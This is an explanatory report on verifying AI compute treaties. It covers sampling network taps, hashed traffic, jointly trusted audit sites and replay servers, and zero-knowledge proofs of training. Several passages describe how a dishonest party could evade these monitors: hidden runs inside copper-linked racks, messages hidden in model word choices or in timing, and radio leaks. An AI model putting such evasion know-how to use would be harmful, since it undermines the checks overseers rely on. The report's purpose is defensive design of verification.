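The traffic inside the cluster is far larger. In the Llama run, each chip sent at least 12 GB to other servers per step, or about 200 terabytes for the whole cluster. Across a million steps, this comes to about 200 exabytes, which is more than 800 times the capacity of Meta's storage system and too much for any prover to keep.

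Cankaya therefore proposes to sample this traffic. A splitter on every optical cable diverts 5 or 10% of the light to a switch, which connects one randomly chosen cable at a time to a recording device, so the prover can't predict which cable will be next. Recording one ten-thousandth of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for every 256 chips, or 0.2% of the price of the hardware.

The prover would label its data with the job, model layer and training step. If the device recorded a gradient from step 400,000 of the Llama run, the trusted cluster could load the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeat the training up to that step and check whether the gradient matches. A match would considerably strengthen a training transcript, because it would show that this cluster was doing that work at the time. Weight snapshots serve the same purpose, but they depend on firmware inside the prover's chips.

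A hash of the sample is enough only if the prover can reproduce the gradient bit for bit, which Cankaya considers speculative. Otherwise the tap would have to store the sampled data itself, and the prover would have to keep these secrets from leaving the building.

Many short cables in existing clusters use a type of fiber that leaves too little light to split. Replacing the equipment at their ends would cost about 1% of the data center's price, while ordering suitable equipment from the start would cost about 0.1%. Based on measurements from Meta's data centers, Cankaya thinks even a 10% loss of light would make links fail noticeably more often, and a brief fault on one link can disrupt a whole training run.

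The supply of optical switches also limits the scheme, which needs one for every 256 chips. By Cankaya's figures, the world could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, which would require about 390,000 switches. Makers produced about 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will produce just over 50,000 in 2029. A worldwide agreement would probably have to begin with taps at the edge and add the others over several years.

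For these reasons the scheme is much closer to verifying that a cluster only serves models than to verifying how it trained one. In reply to a reader of the overview, Cankaya suggested starting with checks on served models and relying on tests of finished models until checks on training are ready. Runs that span several data centers would be even harder to verify, because the cables between the centers are long and carry huge amounts of data. Cankaya would treat each site separately and sample the links between sites.

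### Traffic that never reaches a tap

Neighboring chips usually exchange data over copper, and nobody can split an electrical signal the way a piece of glass splits light. A tap would have to read the signal and send it on again, which adds a delay. The makers of the switches or signal boosters would have to build this function into their products, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before production could start. Until then, the taps on the optical cables will miss any computation that stays within one server or rack.

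How much this matters depends on how many chips share copper links. An H100 server has eight. At the speed Meta achieved, they would perform about 10^23 operations in a year, a third of what it took to train GPT-3. Nvidia now connects 72 chips by copper in a single rack. If each were three times as fast as an H100, the rack would perform about 2.7 × 10^24 operations in a year, still well below the European threshold of 10^25.

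The gap is growing, however. Cankaya warns that Nvidia's planned 576-chip rack could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. That looks exaggerated for the largest runs. To match Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations within a year, each of the 576 chips would have to work about 70 times as fast as Meta's H100s did. But such a rack could carry out many smaller runs that a treaty might forbid. More than 9,000 of Google's chips can form a single unit, and its optical links are unusually hard to split. If the verifier could tap only the cables between units, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one unit without any of its traffic crossing a tap.

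Cankaya answers that a hidden run still needs instructions and data from outside, and its results have to leave. Taps at the edge record both, and taps on the storage network can reveal that someone has loaded an undeclared model. They can't reveal extra, secret use of a declared one. The argument also has a gap for training runs, because their results don't have to leave at once. A prover could keep the forbidden weights in the cluster until it withdrew from the agreement and removed the taps. Regularly wiping the chips' memory would make this harder.

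Network taps are one of six layers of verification in the report by Baker and colleagues, each meant to provide evidence independently of the others. Taps on whole servers are easier to build than taps on individual chips, but they miss the traffic inside the server. Baker and colleagues would prefer to move the taps closer to the chips. In the strongest version, a tap on every AI chip records random samples of all the data going in and out, including the small programs the chip executes. This would be hard to build because the taps would have to handle terabytes per second on links whose designs are secret, and chipmakers package the memory together with the chip. One tap's full record would fill a one-terabyte disk in as little as a tenth of a second.

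The two designs also differ in how the verifier interprets the samples. Baker and colleagues want to infer from them that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. They call this an unsolved problem, though the verifier could try to predict the traffic from the code or reconstruct the code from the traffic. Cankaya avoids much of the problem by making the prover explain each sample and then repeating the computation. Baker and colleagues also rely more on both sides vetting the same devices. They expect outside devices to leave sizable margins of error, so their taps would best suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

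Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would place the secure processor that issues the receipts described earlier beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. There it could also check the traffic between neighboring chips that taps on optical cables miss. Baker and colleagues write that early versions emphasized servers locked to the rules, so that the hardware could prevent violations as well as record them. But both sides would have to trust the secure processor and its enclosure, a kind of trust that Cankaya's design tries to avoid. FlexHEG would also take longer to introduce than taps on existing cables, because the hardware around the chip would have to be redesigned.

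### Matching hashes to files

The verifier can't tell from a hash whether it stands for a customer's question, a checkpoint or a routine message between machines. Without more information, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete file. Cankaya suggests that the prover publish a simplified manifest, which might label one range of hashes as an answer to a customer and the next as a file download. The verifier doesn't have to believe these labels, because the trusted cluster checks them whenever it opens a challenged range.

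The prover must be able to reproduce the hashed data bit for bit, and one way to do this is to store all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates what this would take for a data center with 100,000 chips that produce 200 million tokens per second. Services that show an answer word by word often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a year's traffic would come to 1,260 petabytes, five times the capacity of the storage system Meta used for Llama. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Most of that volume is repeated formatting, which the prover could reconstruct instead of storing. The archive would still contain a year of customers' questions and answers, which are sensitive and which some companies may not be legally allowed to keep.

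The other way is to regenerate the traffic on demand. Ordinary operating systems divide the same data into packets differently each time, so the prover would need special networking software as well as bit-exact determinism in the model. One reader of the overview objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the system would stop the regenerated traffic from matching, and that any software update could introduce one. The reader added that the expense would then push both honest and dishonest work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that widely used software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training.

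Another objection is that a program that judges whether customers used a model for a forbidden purpose will sometimes accuse an honest prover. A cheater could keep its violations rare enough to pass for such errors, and the verifier might learn to ignore the alarms. Cankaya has no full answer yet. The overview calls for tests to establish which errors are normal, and for an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until the cause of an alarm is clear.

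Encryption conflicts with the secure enclaves described in the previous section. If the traffic on a tapped cable is encrypted, the prover has to keep the keys so that the trusted cluster can read the data later. But an enclave is designed to hide those keys from the machine's owner, so the prover may have none to hand over. The parties might have to switch off this protection on the tapped cables. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people who met in Berkeley to plan such systems also found a possible conflict over encrypted network traffic with the strictest security standards for AI developers.

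### Leaks through the tap

The prover's first worry is that the verifier could guess the traffic behind a hash, as it could guess a learning rate. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities, the size of a model's vocabulary. Longer stretches are harder to guess, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes an attacker with a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, which could try 5.2 × 10^20 combinations in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are likely at each point in a sentence, the attacker could guess about seven tokens in that time. The remedy is to send at least ten tokens at a time, or to compute each hash over a hundred packets.

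A corrupted tap might also hide a message in the timing of its hashes or in the properties of the light. To prevent this, the design includes a device, controlled by the prover, that receives the hashes and resends them on a fixed schedule. The verifier's tap gets a copy of what this device sends, so it can detect any change.

A prover could smuggle out the results of hidden work in packet values that the sender can choose freely, such as connection numbers. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites these values with random numbers that neither the prover nor the verifier controls. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them.

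Messages hidden in the model's answers are harder to remove. A model often has several suitable words to choose from, and a prover could encode information in the choice. If the verifier repeats the computation but tolerates small rounding differences, the prover can still hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second. A prover that controlled all the answers could leak the Llama weights in less than two days.

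Bit-exact repetition would close this channel, because every word would then have to match. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post on verifying finished models, lists three measures, at least one of which would be needed to slow hidden training substantially. One is to cut the capacity of such channels below 0.01%. The 0.1 bits per token are about 0.5% of what a token could carry, so if both figures are measured the same way, the channel would have to shrink another fiftyfold. The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds.

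### Pilots

The individual parts of these designs exist, but *Fingerprinting* acknowledges that the complete gateway still needs testing in hardware. A software simulation processed 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Specialized hardware already performs similar tasks at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

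Two pilots described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* have begun to implement parts of this idea. Amodo's system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s also includes network taps. It checks the model's outputs with DiFR, which runs the declared model over a recorded answer and tests statistically whether that model is likely to have produced it. DiFR tolerates rounding differences, so the computation doesn't have to be repeated exactly, but this tolerance leaves some room for hidden messages. DiFR also checks finished models, so this part of the pilot provides little evidence about training. Amodo is working separately on tap design and packet hashing, and is studying whether splitters work on the fastest optical links.

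The other pilot concentrates on attacks. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan, so the company can't steer it away from weak points, and it publishes its results even when a mechanism fails. Amodo's summer 2026 article describes the design of both pilots but gives no measurements from either.

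The choice of hardware will affect how much such pilots can prove. Participants at the Berkeley meeting discussed building demonstration taps from programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or FPGAs, which are more secure. A pilot with network cards can show that hashing and recomputation work together, but the red team would still have to attack the fixed-circuit version before a rival state could rely on it.

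## A jointly trusted computing site for examining secret evidence

A hash from a chip or a network tap proves little until someone compares it with the data it was computed from, which the prover wants to keep secret. Repeating part of a training run also requires the actual weights and training text. Several proposals therefore call for running these checks on computers at a site that both sides control. The prover supplies the secret data, an agreed program examines them, and only the verdict leaves the site.

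### Three designs

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides accept. It has no permanent storage and is air-gapped, meaning it isn't connected to any outside network. It needs enough computing power to run models and repeat short stretches of training. The verifier has to be sure the cluster calculates correctly, and the prover has to be sure it cannot store data or send it out. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. Because different types of chip round numbers differently, Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type used in training.

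Harack and colleagues propose a larger institution, which they call a neutral mutually verified data center. The parties build, maintain and guard it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. It is part of a system for "verifiable confidential computing", which keeps the prover's work private but lets the prover show later exactly what it did. In the prover's own data center, either secure enclaves on the AI chips sign hashes of the work, or new devices in the network hash the traffic. Enclaves are already on the market, but the network devices still need development. A treaty could use both, so that a flaw in the chips would not also defeat the network devices.

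With either approach, the prover later delivers the data behind the hashes to the neutral site, where machines with their own enclaves test the data. The known weaknesses of enclaves matter less there than in the prover's building, because the 2025 attacks required physical access and neither side could open a server alone at a jointly guarded site. However, joint guards would not protect against a flaw that the chipmaker had built into the chip.

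Cankaya's alternative, described in the previous section, puts three small clusters inside the prover's data center, one for each side and one for a third party. Their answers must match before one can leave. Optical splitters give all three clusters the same input, and another splitter sends both sides a copy of the outgoing answer. The verifier's cluster reads the prover's weights, but it can only send out an answer that the prover's cluster has also calculated.

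Aviation, railways and spaceflight already rely on such comparisons, though mostly to catch faults rather than sabotage. To protect against sabotage, the clusters should share as few components and as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all three could let an attacker corrupt them together. An attacker could search for such a flaw in secret, using a replica of the site.

### One audit from delivery to deletion

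Suppose the verifier wants to check ten steps of the Llama run, starting at step 400,000. The prover has already committed to its checkpoints, batches and settings. An audit could combine elements of the three designs as follows.

1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the ten batches, the settings and the checkpoint that should result. In Cankaya's design, the sending end of this one-way link has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The prover monitors the link for any signal going the wrong way.
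2. The prover delivers the starting checkpoint, which takes up about 4 terabytes, and the batches, which take up about 640 megabytes. If the site is in another country, couriers can carry the encrypted disks and the decryption keys separately.
3. The site hashes the data it has received. If a hash does not match, the prover has failed and the audit ends.
4. The site checks that both sides have signed the test program, then runs it. The program repeats the ten steps and compares the result with the committed checkpoint. It also tests whether the batches and settings comply with the rules, for example by searching the text for prohibited biological sequences.
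5. The site sends out "passed" or "failed" in a format that the parties have fixed in advance.
6. The site deletes the prover's data.

The parties need proof of the deletion, because a machine that kept a copy could leak it later. One method is to fill the memory with random numbers, leaving no room for anything else, and then ask the machine for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, but hours for solid-state disks. These disks also have spare capacity that the computer normally cannot reach. An early test by Amodo appears to have left about 110 terabytes of this capacity unwiped on a single rack, enough for 27 checkpoints of the Llama model. Shavit's rule against permanent storage avoids this problem.

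### How much a verdict can reveal

A message chosen from N possibilities carries at most log2(N) bits, no matter how much secret data the program has read.

| What the verifier sees | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| "Passed" or "failed" | 1 bit |
| "Passed", "failed" or no answer, because the clusters disagreed | 1.6 bits |
| One of four fixed answers | 2 bits |
| "Passed" or "failed", sent at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments | 11 bits |
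| 300 separate verdicts | 300 bits |
| For comparison, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 × 10^12 bits |

The four-answer format comes from Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya cites. In this protocol, a language model reads private files and may reply only true, false, unsure or error.

Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Even at a million one-bit verdicts a day, sending out the Llama weights would take about 18,000 years. The site could release even less information by issuing one verdict for a whole group of audits.

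Even a few bits can be valuable. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, which would be enough to find a learning rate or identify which of several known training methods the prover uses. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. The result is a single bit, but it could expose a weakness in the prover's armed forces.

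Reading the test program beforehand does not fully protect the prover, because the verifier may keep its test questions secret. Harack and colleagues suggest several remedies. Experts from neutral countries could review the secret questions, or the parties could develop public programs that check whether a private test does what its owner says. The site could also replace parts of a private test at random with published equivalents and see whether the results change sharply. These remedies are only partial, because the reviewers and the checking programs also have to be trustworthy.

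### Timing, radio signals and people

These limits apply only if the verdict is all that leaves the site. A corrupted computer could also hide a message in the timing of its answer or in the light that carries it. Cankaya proposes the same remedy as for network taps, which is to have a device controlled by the prover resend the answer. The device converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light.

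Stopping the verifier's computer from disagreeing on purpose is harder. Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each deliberate disagreement, which may be too low, since a computer that could spoil any one of 1,000 audits could leak about ten bits by choosing which one to spoil. Wiping all memory after each audit would make this much harder, because the computer could no longer carry a secret from one audit to the next.

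Computers also give off radio waves and send faint signals along their power lines, which Cankaya regards as the fastest hidden channels to guard against. Enclosures and filters weaken these signals, and jammers can mask them with noise. The audit site needs much stricter protection than the prover's main data center, because the verifier's own programmable computers work there on the prover's weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The site's small size makes extreme precautions more practical than at a whole data center. Cankaya has not yet settled how to power the site securely.

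Both sides also want to watch the site continuously, but cameras and sensors have to send signals out, and those signals can carry secrets. Harack and colleagues note that if the monitoring equipment is air-gapped too, the parties need some other way to check that nobody has tampered with it. They suggest that a site with a few permitted, tightly controlled connections might be easier to monitor than one with none.

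People can also leak secrets. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another. Harack and colleagues would use human assessors mainly for cases that automated tests cannot resolve. An assessor would examine only the material the prover had agreed to show, then report one bit per judgment, possibly by raising a flag visible from far outside the building.

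Because nobody can wipe an assessor's memory afterward, Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for governments or important AI companies for some years. They say assessors might have to live in isolation for years in extreme cases, but think this would be unworkable in most situations. As a milder precedent, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

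### The replay servers in Plan A

A dispute over a plan published in July 2026 shows how hard it is to protect secrets that take up little space. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Both countries would take part in the audits, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

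Plan A relies partly on replay servers to ensure that clusters only serve finished models. The replay servers are a much smaller group of computers that use code and weights from an approved list to repeat a random sample of the work recorded by network taps.

A reviewer of the plan's verification proposals estimated that replay servers with 1% of the data center's computing power could check one computation in a thousand if each repetition took ten times as much computing as the original. A prover could then expect to run about 1,000 forbidden computations before being caught. Their total would be small if the rules also limited the size of each one.

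The same reviewer considered the risk to the prover's secrets serious. In Plan A only the verifier has to trust the replay servers, so the prover may fear that they contain hidden transmitters. The reviewer cited an experiment that compressed a model's weights sixteenfold with little loss of ability. Even with that compression, sending out the Llama weights at 1,000 bits per second would take about 13 years, but sending a 20-page description of a new training method would take only about eight minutes. The reviewer concluded that the servers would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive information about users.

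One of the plan's authors agreed that this was a potential problem, especially for versions of Plan A with less openness than the default, in which most of this material is supposed to be open anyway. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, notes that the plan calls for radical transparency about how AI systems are trained. The plan's author proposed further research on how far the parties could limit hidden transmissions from a server that only the verifier trusts.

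The reply is reasonable for states that have already agreed to disclose their training methods, but it does not help a state that wants to prove compliance while keeping its methods secret. Leaking customers' conversations would also be harmful even if the methods were public.

### Replay on machines the verifier does not trust

If the prover supplied the replay machines, its weights and code would stay on hardware it trusts, but the verifier would need another way to rule out false results.

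In Cankaya's design, each side can combine a fast computer it does not trust (the executor) with a simple one it does trust (the instructor). The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a computation but withholds the prover's claimed result, so that the executor cannot simply copy it. The executor returns its own result, which the instructor compares with the claim. The parties would also have to make sure that nobody had stored false answers in the executor beforehand.

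The instructor can be simple enough for experts to check thoroughly, because it mainly compares data. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research system in which a small device checks a processor's work before any result leaves the computer. The device's logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. TrustGuard assumes a single device that everyone trusts, but in Cankaya's design each party would have its own.

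The review of Plan A also discusses a scheme in which the prover controls the entire replay server. The verifier sees only hashes of the recorded traffic and of the server's inputs and outputs. It cannot read the program, but it can enforce limits on the data and computation needed to reproduce each output. Both sides would probably have to trust the device that computes the hashes.

Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 to set these limits so that a cluster can serve models but not train them. The server starts from weights and code that the prover has committed to and can no longer change. To reproduce an answer, it needs only about 2 megabytes of extra data for a million tokens of input, and little computation. Reproducing the result of a training run on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much of both. The prover could try to hide the run by splitting it into single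 steps, but each step would need the current weights and the optimizer's state. For a large model today, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, up to ten million times as much as the input for an ordinary answer.

The reviewer found the proposal promising but had not yet established whether it works. A Plan A author who replied was also optimistic, but asked how the verifier would know that the committed weights were on the approved list. Even if the proposal works, it can only show that a cluster did not train a model. The verifier would still have to examine the training itself to check how a declared run proceeded.

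### Who supplies the chips, and where the site stands

Shavit's trusted cluster needs chips that both sides accept, but nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate inspections of the other equipment would not reassure both sides either, because if the verifier examined a device in its own laboratory after the prover had, the prover could suspect the verifier of altering it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a joint inspection facility where engineers from both sides work on the same equipment. Simple components, such as network devices, could also come from older factories under joint supervision. If each side brings its own chips, as in Cankaya's design, a cluster whose chips differ from the prover's must imitate their arithmetic, which makes repeating the computation slower.

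The two later designs also differ on where to put the site. Cankaya's preferred design keeps the examination inside the prover's data center, so that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But giving every data center its own site creates more places where secrets could leak. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, though provers would have to move their data there. For 300 segments of the Llama run, the starting checkpoints alone would fill about 1.2 petabytes, or about fifty large disks.

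Harack and colleagues favor putting the site in a neutral country because each side would fear theft or manipulation on the other's territory. Any host could still seize the building by force, so the prover and the verifier might each reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent. Having several sites in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

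Harack and colleagues also suggest moving some of the training to neutral sites. The verifier could then check a model before it left the site, and a state that abandoned the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there. Alternatively, the prover's own data center could encrypt each finished model with keys from both sides. The prover could not use the model until the model passed the audit and the verifier released its key. This would prevent the prover from benefiting from a forbidden run before anyone detected it, but would also let the verifier delay the use of a legitimate model.

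The site can be much smaller than the cluster it checks. Cankaya thinks it might fit into three server racks. The 4-terabyte Llama checkpoint would fill the memory of 50 H100s, so a single server would not be enough. A rack of 72 chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 15 days to repeat 300 ten-step segments of the Llama run. The three clusters could work at the same time, but each would need that much computing power. For a run of 10^27 operations with the same number of steps, the work would take more than a year. Checking 300 single steps instead would reduce this to about 40 days. Shavit suggests another way to keep the site small. The prover would answer follow-up questions about the run using its own cluster, and the trusted cluster would only confirm the answers.

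None of the three designs has been built. The closest precedents come from nuclear arms control. CIVET, a system for examining warheads, analyzes secret radiation measurements on simple hardware with jointly developed software and gives inspectors only a pass or fail result. A similar system, TRIS, uses custom hardware to analyze a compressed radiation spectrum. Both do far simpler calculations than an AI audit would require, so they are better evidence for limiting what inspectors see than for the feasibility of a secure AI site.

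Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that construction of a neutral data center could plausibly begin immediately, but that the main technical obstacles were security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Cankaya's 2026 draft still lists as open questions how to install each side's computers safely and how much leakage the parties could accept.

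## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A jointly trusted site requires guards, inspectors and chips that both sides accept, because the prover has to hand its secret evidence to machines it does not fully control. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting the prover run the check on its own computers, keeping its weights, data and code to itself. The prover then sends the verifier a file, which the verifier can use to confirm that the check passed without learning anything else or having to trust those computers. The obstacle is that producing a proof usually takes far more computation than the work it covers.

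### A proof about a secret number

A small example shows how such a proof works. Both sides agree to work with powers of 2 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The prover's secret is x = 7. It publishes y = 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128, and wants to show that it knows x without revealing it. Anyone could find x here by trying all the powers, but nobody knows a practical way to find it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

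1. The prover picks a random number, r = 4, and sends t = 16, the remainder of 2^4.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, say c = 3.
3. The prover calculates r + c·x = 4 + 21 = 25. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so it can subtract 22 and send s = 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s and t × y^c leave the same remainder. Here 2^3 = 8, and 16 × 13^3 = 35,152 also leaves 8.

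A prover that doesn't know x can prepare a correct answer for one value of c, but there are 11 possible values, so it will usually fail. If it could answer two different challenges for the same t, it could work out x from the difference between the answers. With larger numbers, the chance of a lucky guess becomes negligible.

The verifier learns nothing about x, because the random r hides the term c·x. The verifier could have written the whole exchange alone by choosing c and s first and then calculating a t that fits. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if its record could be produced without the secret in this way, because such a record cannot reveal the secret.

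The prover usually replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of its own first message. Because the prover cannot control the hash's output, it can produce the whole proof alone and send it as one file.

### From a training step to equations

Proofs about computations also rely on the remainders left after division by a prime number p. These remainders form a finite field, a set of p numbers that a computer can add, subtract, multiply and divide without rounding.

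Weights are fractions, so the prover first turns them into whole numbers. With a scale of 100 and p = 10,007, a weight of 0.25 becomes 25. An input of −1.5 becomes −150, which the field represents as 10,007 − 150 = 9,857. The product 25 × 9,857 leaves a remainder of 6,257 when divided by p, which represents −3,750. Dividing by the scale twice gives −0.375, which equals 0.25 × −1.5.

A training step then becomes a long list of equations.

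- In a matrix multiplication, every output equals a sum of inputs times weights.
- Some functions in a model are hard to write as sums and products. For these, both sides use a public table of all valid pairs of input and output, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.
- The gradients require further matrix multiplications and tables.
- For the simplest optimizer, each new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient.

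The prover commits to all the values in these equations and proves that they satisfy every one. It doesn't have to go through the equations one by one, because a random challenge can test many of them together. Freivalds' algorithm, a classic method for checking a matrix product, illustrates this. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, with

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50],

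where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks a random vector, r = (2, 9), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (64, 86), so A(Br) is (236, 536), and Cr is also (236, 536). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (236, 545). In a finite field, a false product passes with a probability of at most 1/p. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, a size that occurs in the Llama model, the multiplication takes 4.4 trillion products and the check only 0.8 billion.

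Proof systems for neural networks mostly use a related method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists sumcheck, commitments and table lookups as the main building blocks. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of challenge and answer. The prover can use commitments to keep the matrices hidden throughout.

These shortcuts depend on exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so on a chip the two can differ slightly even when C is what the chip should have produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the check would then reject honest work. Most existing systems therefore prove a whole-number version of the computation. That may be enough for a single answer from a finished model, but rounding differences accumulate during training, so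 the whole-number version would end with different weights from those the cluster actually produced.

### The price of proving every step

Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, proves the training of image classifiers. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), it proves each iteration separately and then combines the proofs into a single short one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of 882 seconds per iteration for a network with 10 million weights. The verifier can check the result in 0.13 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B has 40,000 times as many weights and was trained for about a million iterations. Even for Kaizen's small network, a million iterations would take 28 years to prove.

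The time needed to prove an update depends heavily on the design of the network and the proof. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Its method handles layers and training steps in parallel instead of in sequence.

The best-documented system for language models is VeriLoRA, which *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced under its earlier name. It covers low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices. Proving one training step for a model with 13 billion weights takes about 250 seconds on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. When Xia and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on VeriLoRA, measured it again, the same step took 327 seconds with a text of 2,048 tokens. For a model with 7 billion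 weights, proving a step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself, depending on the length of the text. With that slowdown, proving the 67-day Llama run on the same number of chips would take between 900 and 2,000 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a still higher estimate from Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead for training at about 5 × 10^5. That would turn 67 days into about 90,000 years.

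Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so many computing resources. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built to multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. For a single fine-tuning step of the 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on one chip only because it handles the layers one at a time. The prover must then commit to all these values, which takes further computation.

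Proving a model's answers takes less computation than proving its training, because it involves no gradients or updates. zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving has since become much faster. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, this is about 3 trillion operations per second, or a little under 1% of what each chip achieved in the Llama run. Attestable's system works on models that already use 8-bit whole numbers, so the result does not carry over directly to training with rounded fractions. But it suggests that zero-knowledge proofs need not take many thousands of times as much computation as the work they verify.

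Software errors can also undermine a mathematically sound proof. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked version of zkLLM's public code did not tie the proof to the actual values of the weights, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass. A rival state would have to examine the verification software as closely as it would a network tap.

### The 2026 blueprint

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in which the prover records hashes throughout the run and later proves only the parts that the verifier selects. The proof checks the chip's own rounded arithmetic instead of a whole-number substitute. The design covers dense pre-training, the long first stage of training for a model that uses all its weights on every token.

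Before the run:

1. The prover writes a detailed description of one training step. It specifies the layers, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the communication between chips and the way the software selects each batch.
2. The prover publishes one hash covering this description, the training data and the starting weights.
3. The verifier commits to a secret random seed, which will later decide what to check.
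4. The verifier picks random items from the committed data. The prover carries out one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the description. This "genesis proof" shows that the description matches a program that really runs.

During the run:

5. At every step, the chips compute a Merkle root for each of six intermediate results in every layer. Llama's 126 layers would produce 756 roots per step. The prover links them in a chain, so that it cannot later change or insert a step.
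6. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic, as an outside witness that the run took place.
7. The prover keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which for Llama would take 81 terabytes.

When the verifier issues a challenge:

8. The verifier signs the latest link in the chain, which fixes everything before it, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check.
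9. The prover loads the stored weights and repeats the selected work on its own chips.
10. The prover feeds the results to a public checking program, which runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The program checks that the numbers match the published roots, that the selected calculations are right, and that data sent between servers match the hashes from the taps.
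11. The verifier receives the word "pass" and a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

The verifier never sees the description, the data or the weights, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect it to learn the number of layers, the model's approximate size and the length of the run. They note that existing proposals for zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the architecture, which their design keeps private.

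The checking program handles rounded arithmetic by splitting each number into whole-number parts. In the 16-bit format that Meta used, 1.5 is 192 × 2^−7 and 2.5 is 160 × 2^−6. To check their product, the program confirms that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the exponents add up to −13, which gives 3.75. It uses further equations to check that the chip rounded correctly when it added this product to the running total. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

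Checking every multiplication in a step this way would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations. Freivalds' shortcut does not work on rounded numbers, so the program recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product, and fewer for attention. This cuts the total to about 2.6 × 10^13 equations. If at least 1% of the entries in a matrix are false, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. A prover that changed only a few entries would probably go undetected.

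The design needs two kinds of hash. The chips use Poseidon, which takes only about 75 equations to check inside a proof. The taps use SHA-256, which takes about 7,500 equations, but specialized hardware can compute it fast enough to keep up with the network.

The prover can also commit in advance to a limit on the run's total computation. Each proof then includes a running total and shows that it is still below the limit. A prover that wanted to exceed the limit would have to hide something large, and the blueprint describes how each method would leave traces:

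- If the weight matrices are larger than declared, their Merkle proofs have the wrong shape.
- If the model has extra layers, the gradients at the last declared layer don't match the description.
- If the run has extra steps, the taps count more exchanges between servers than the prover declared.
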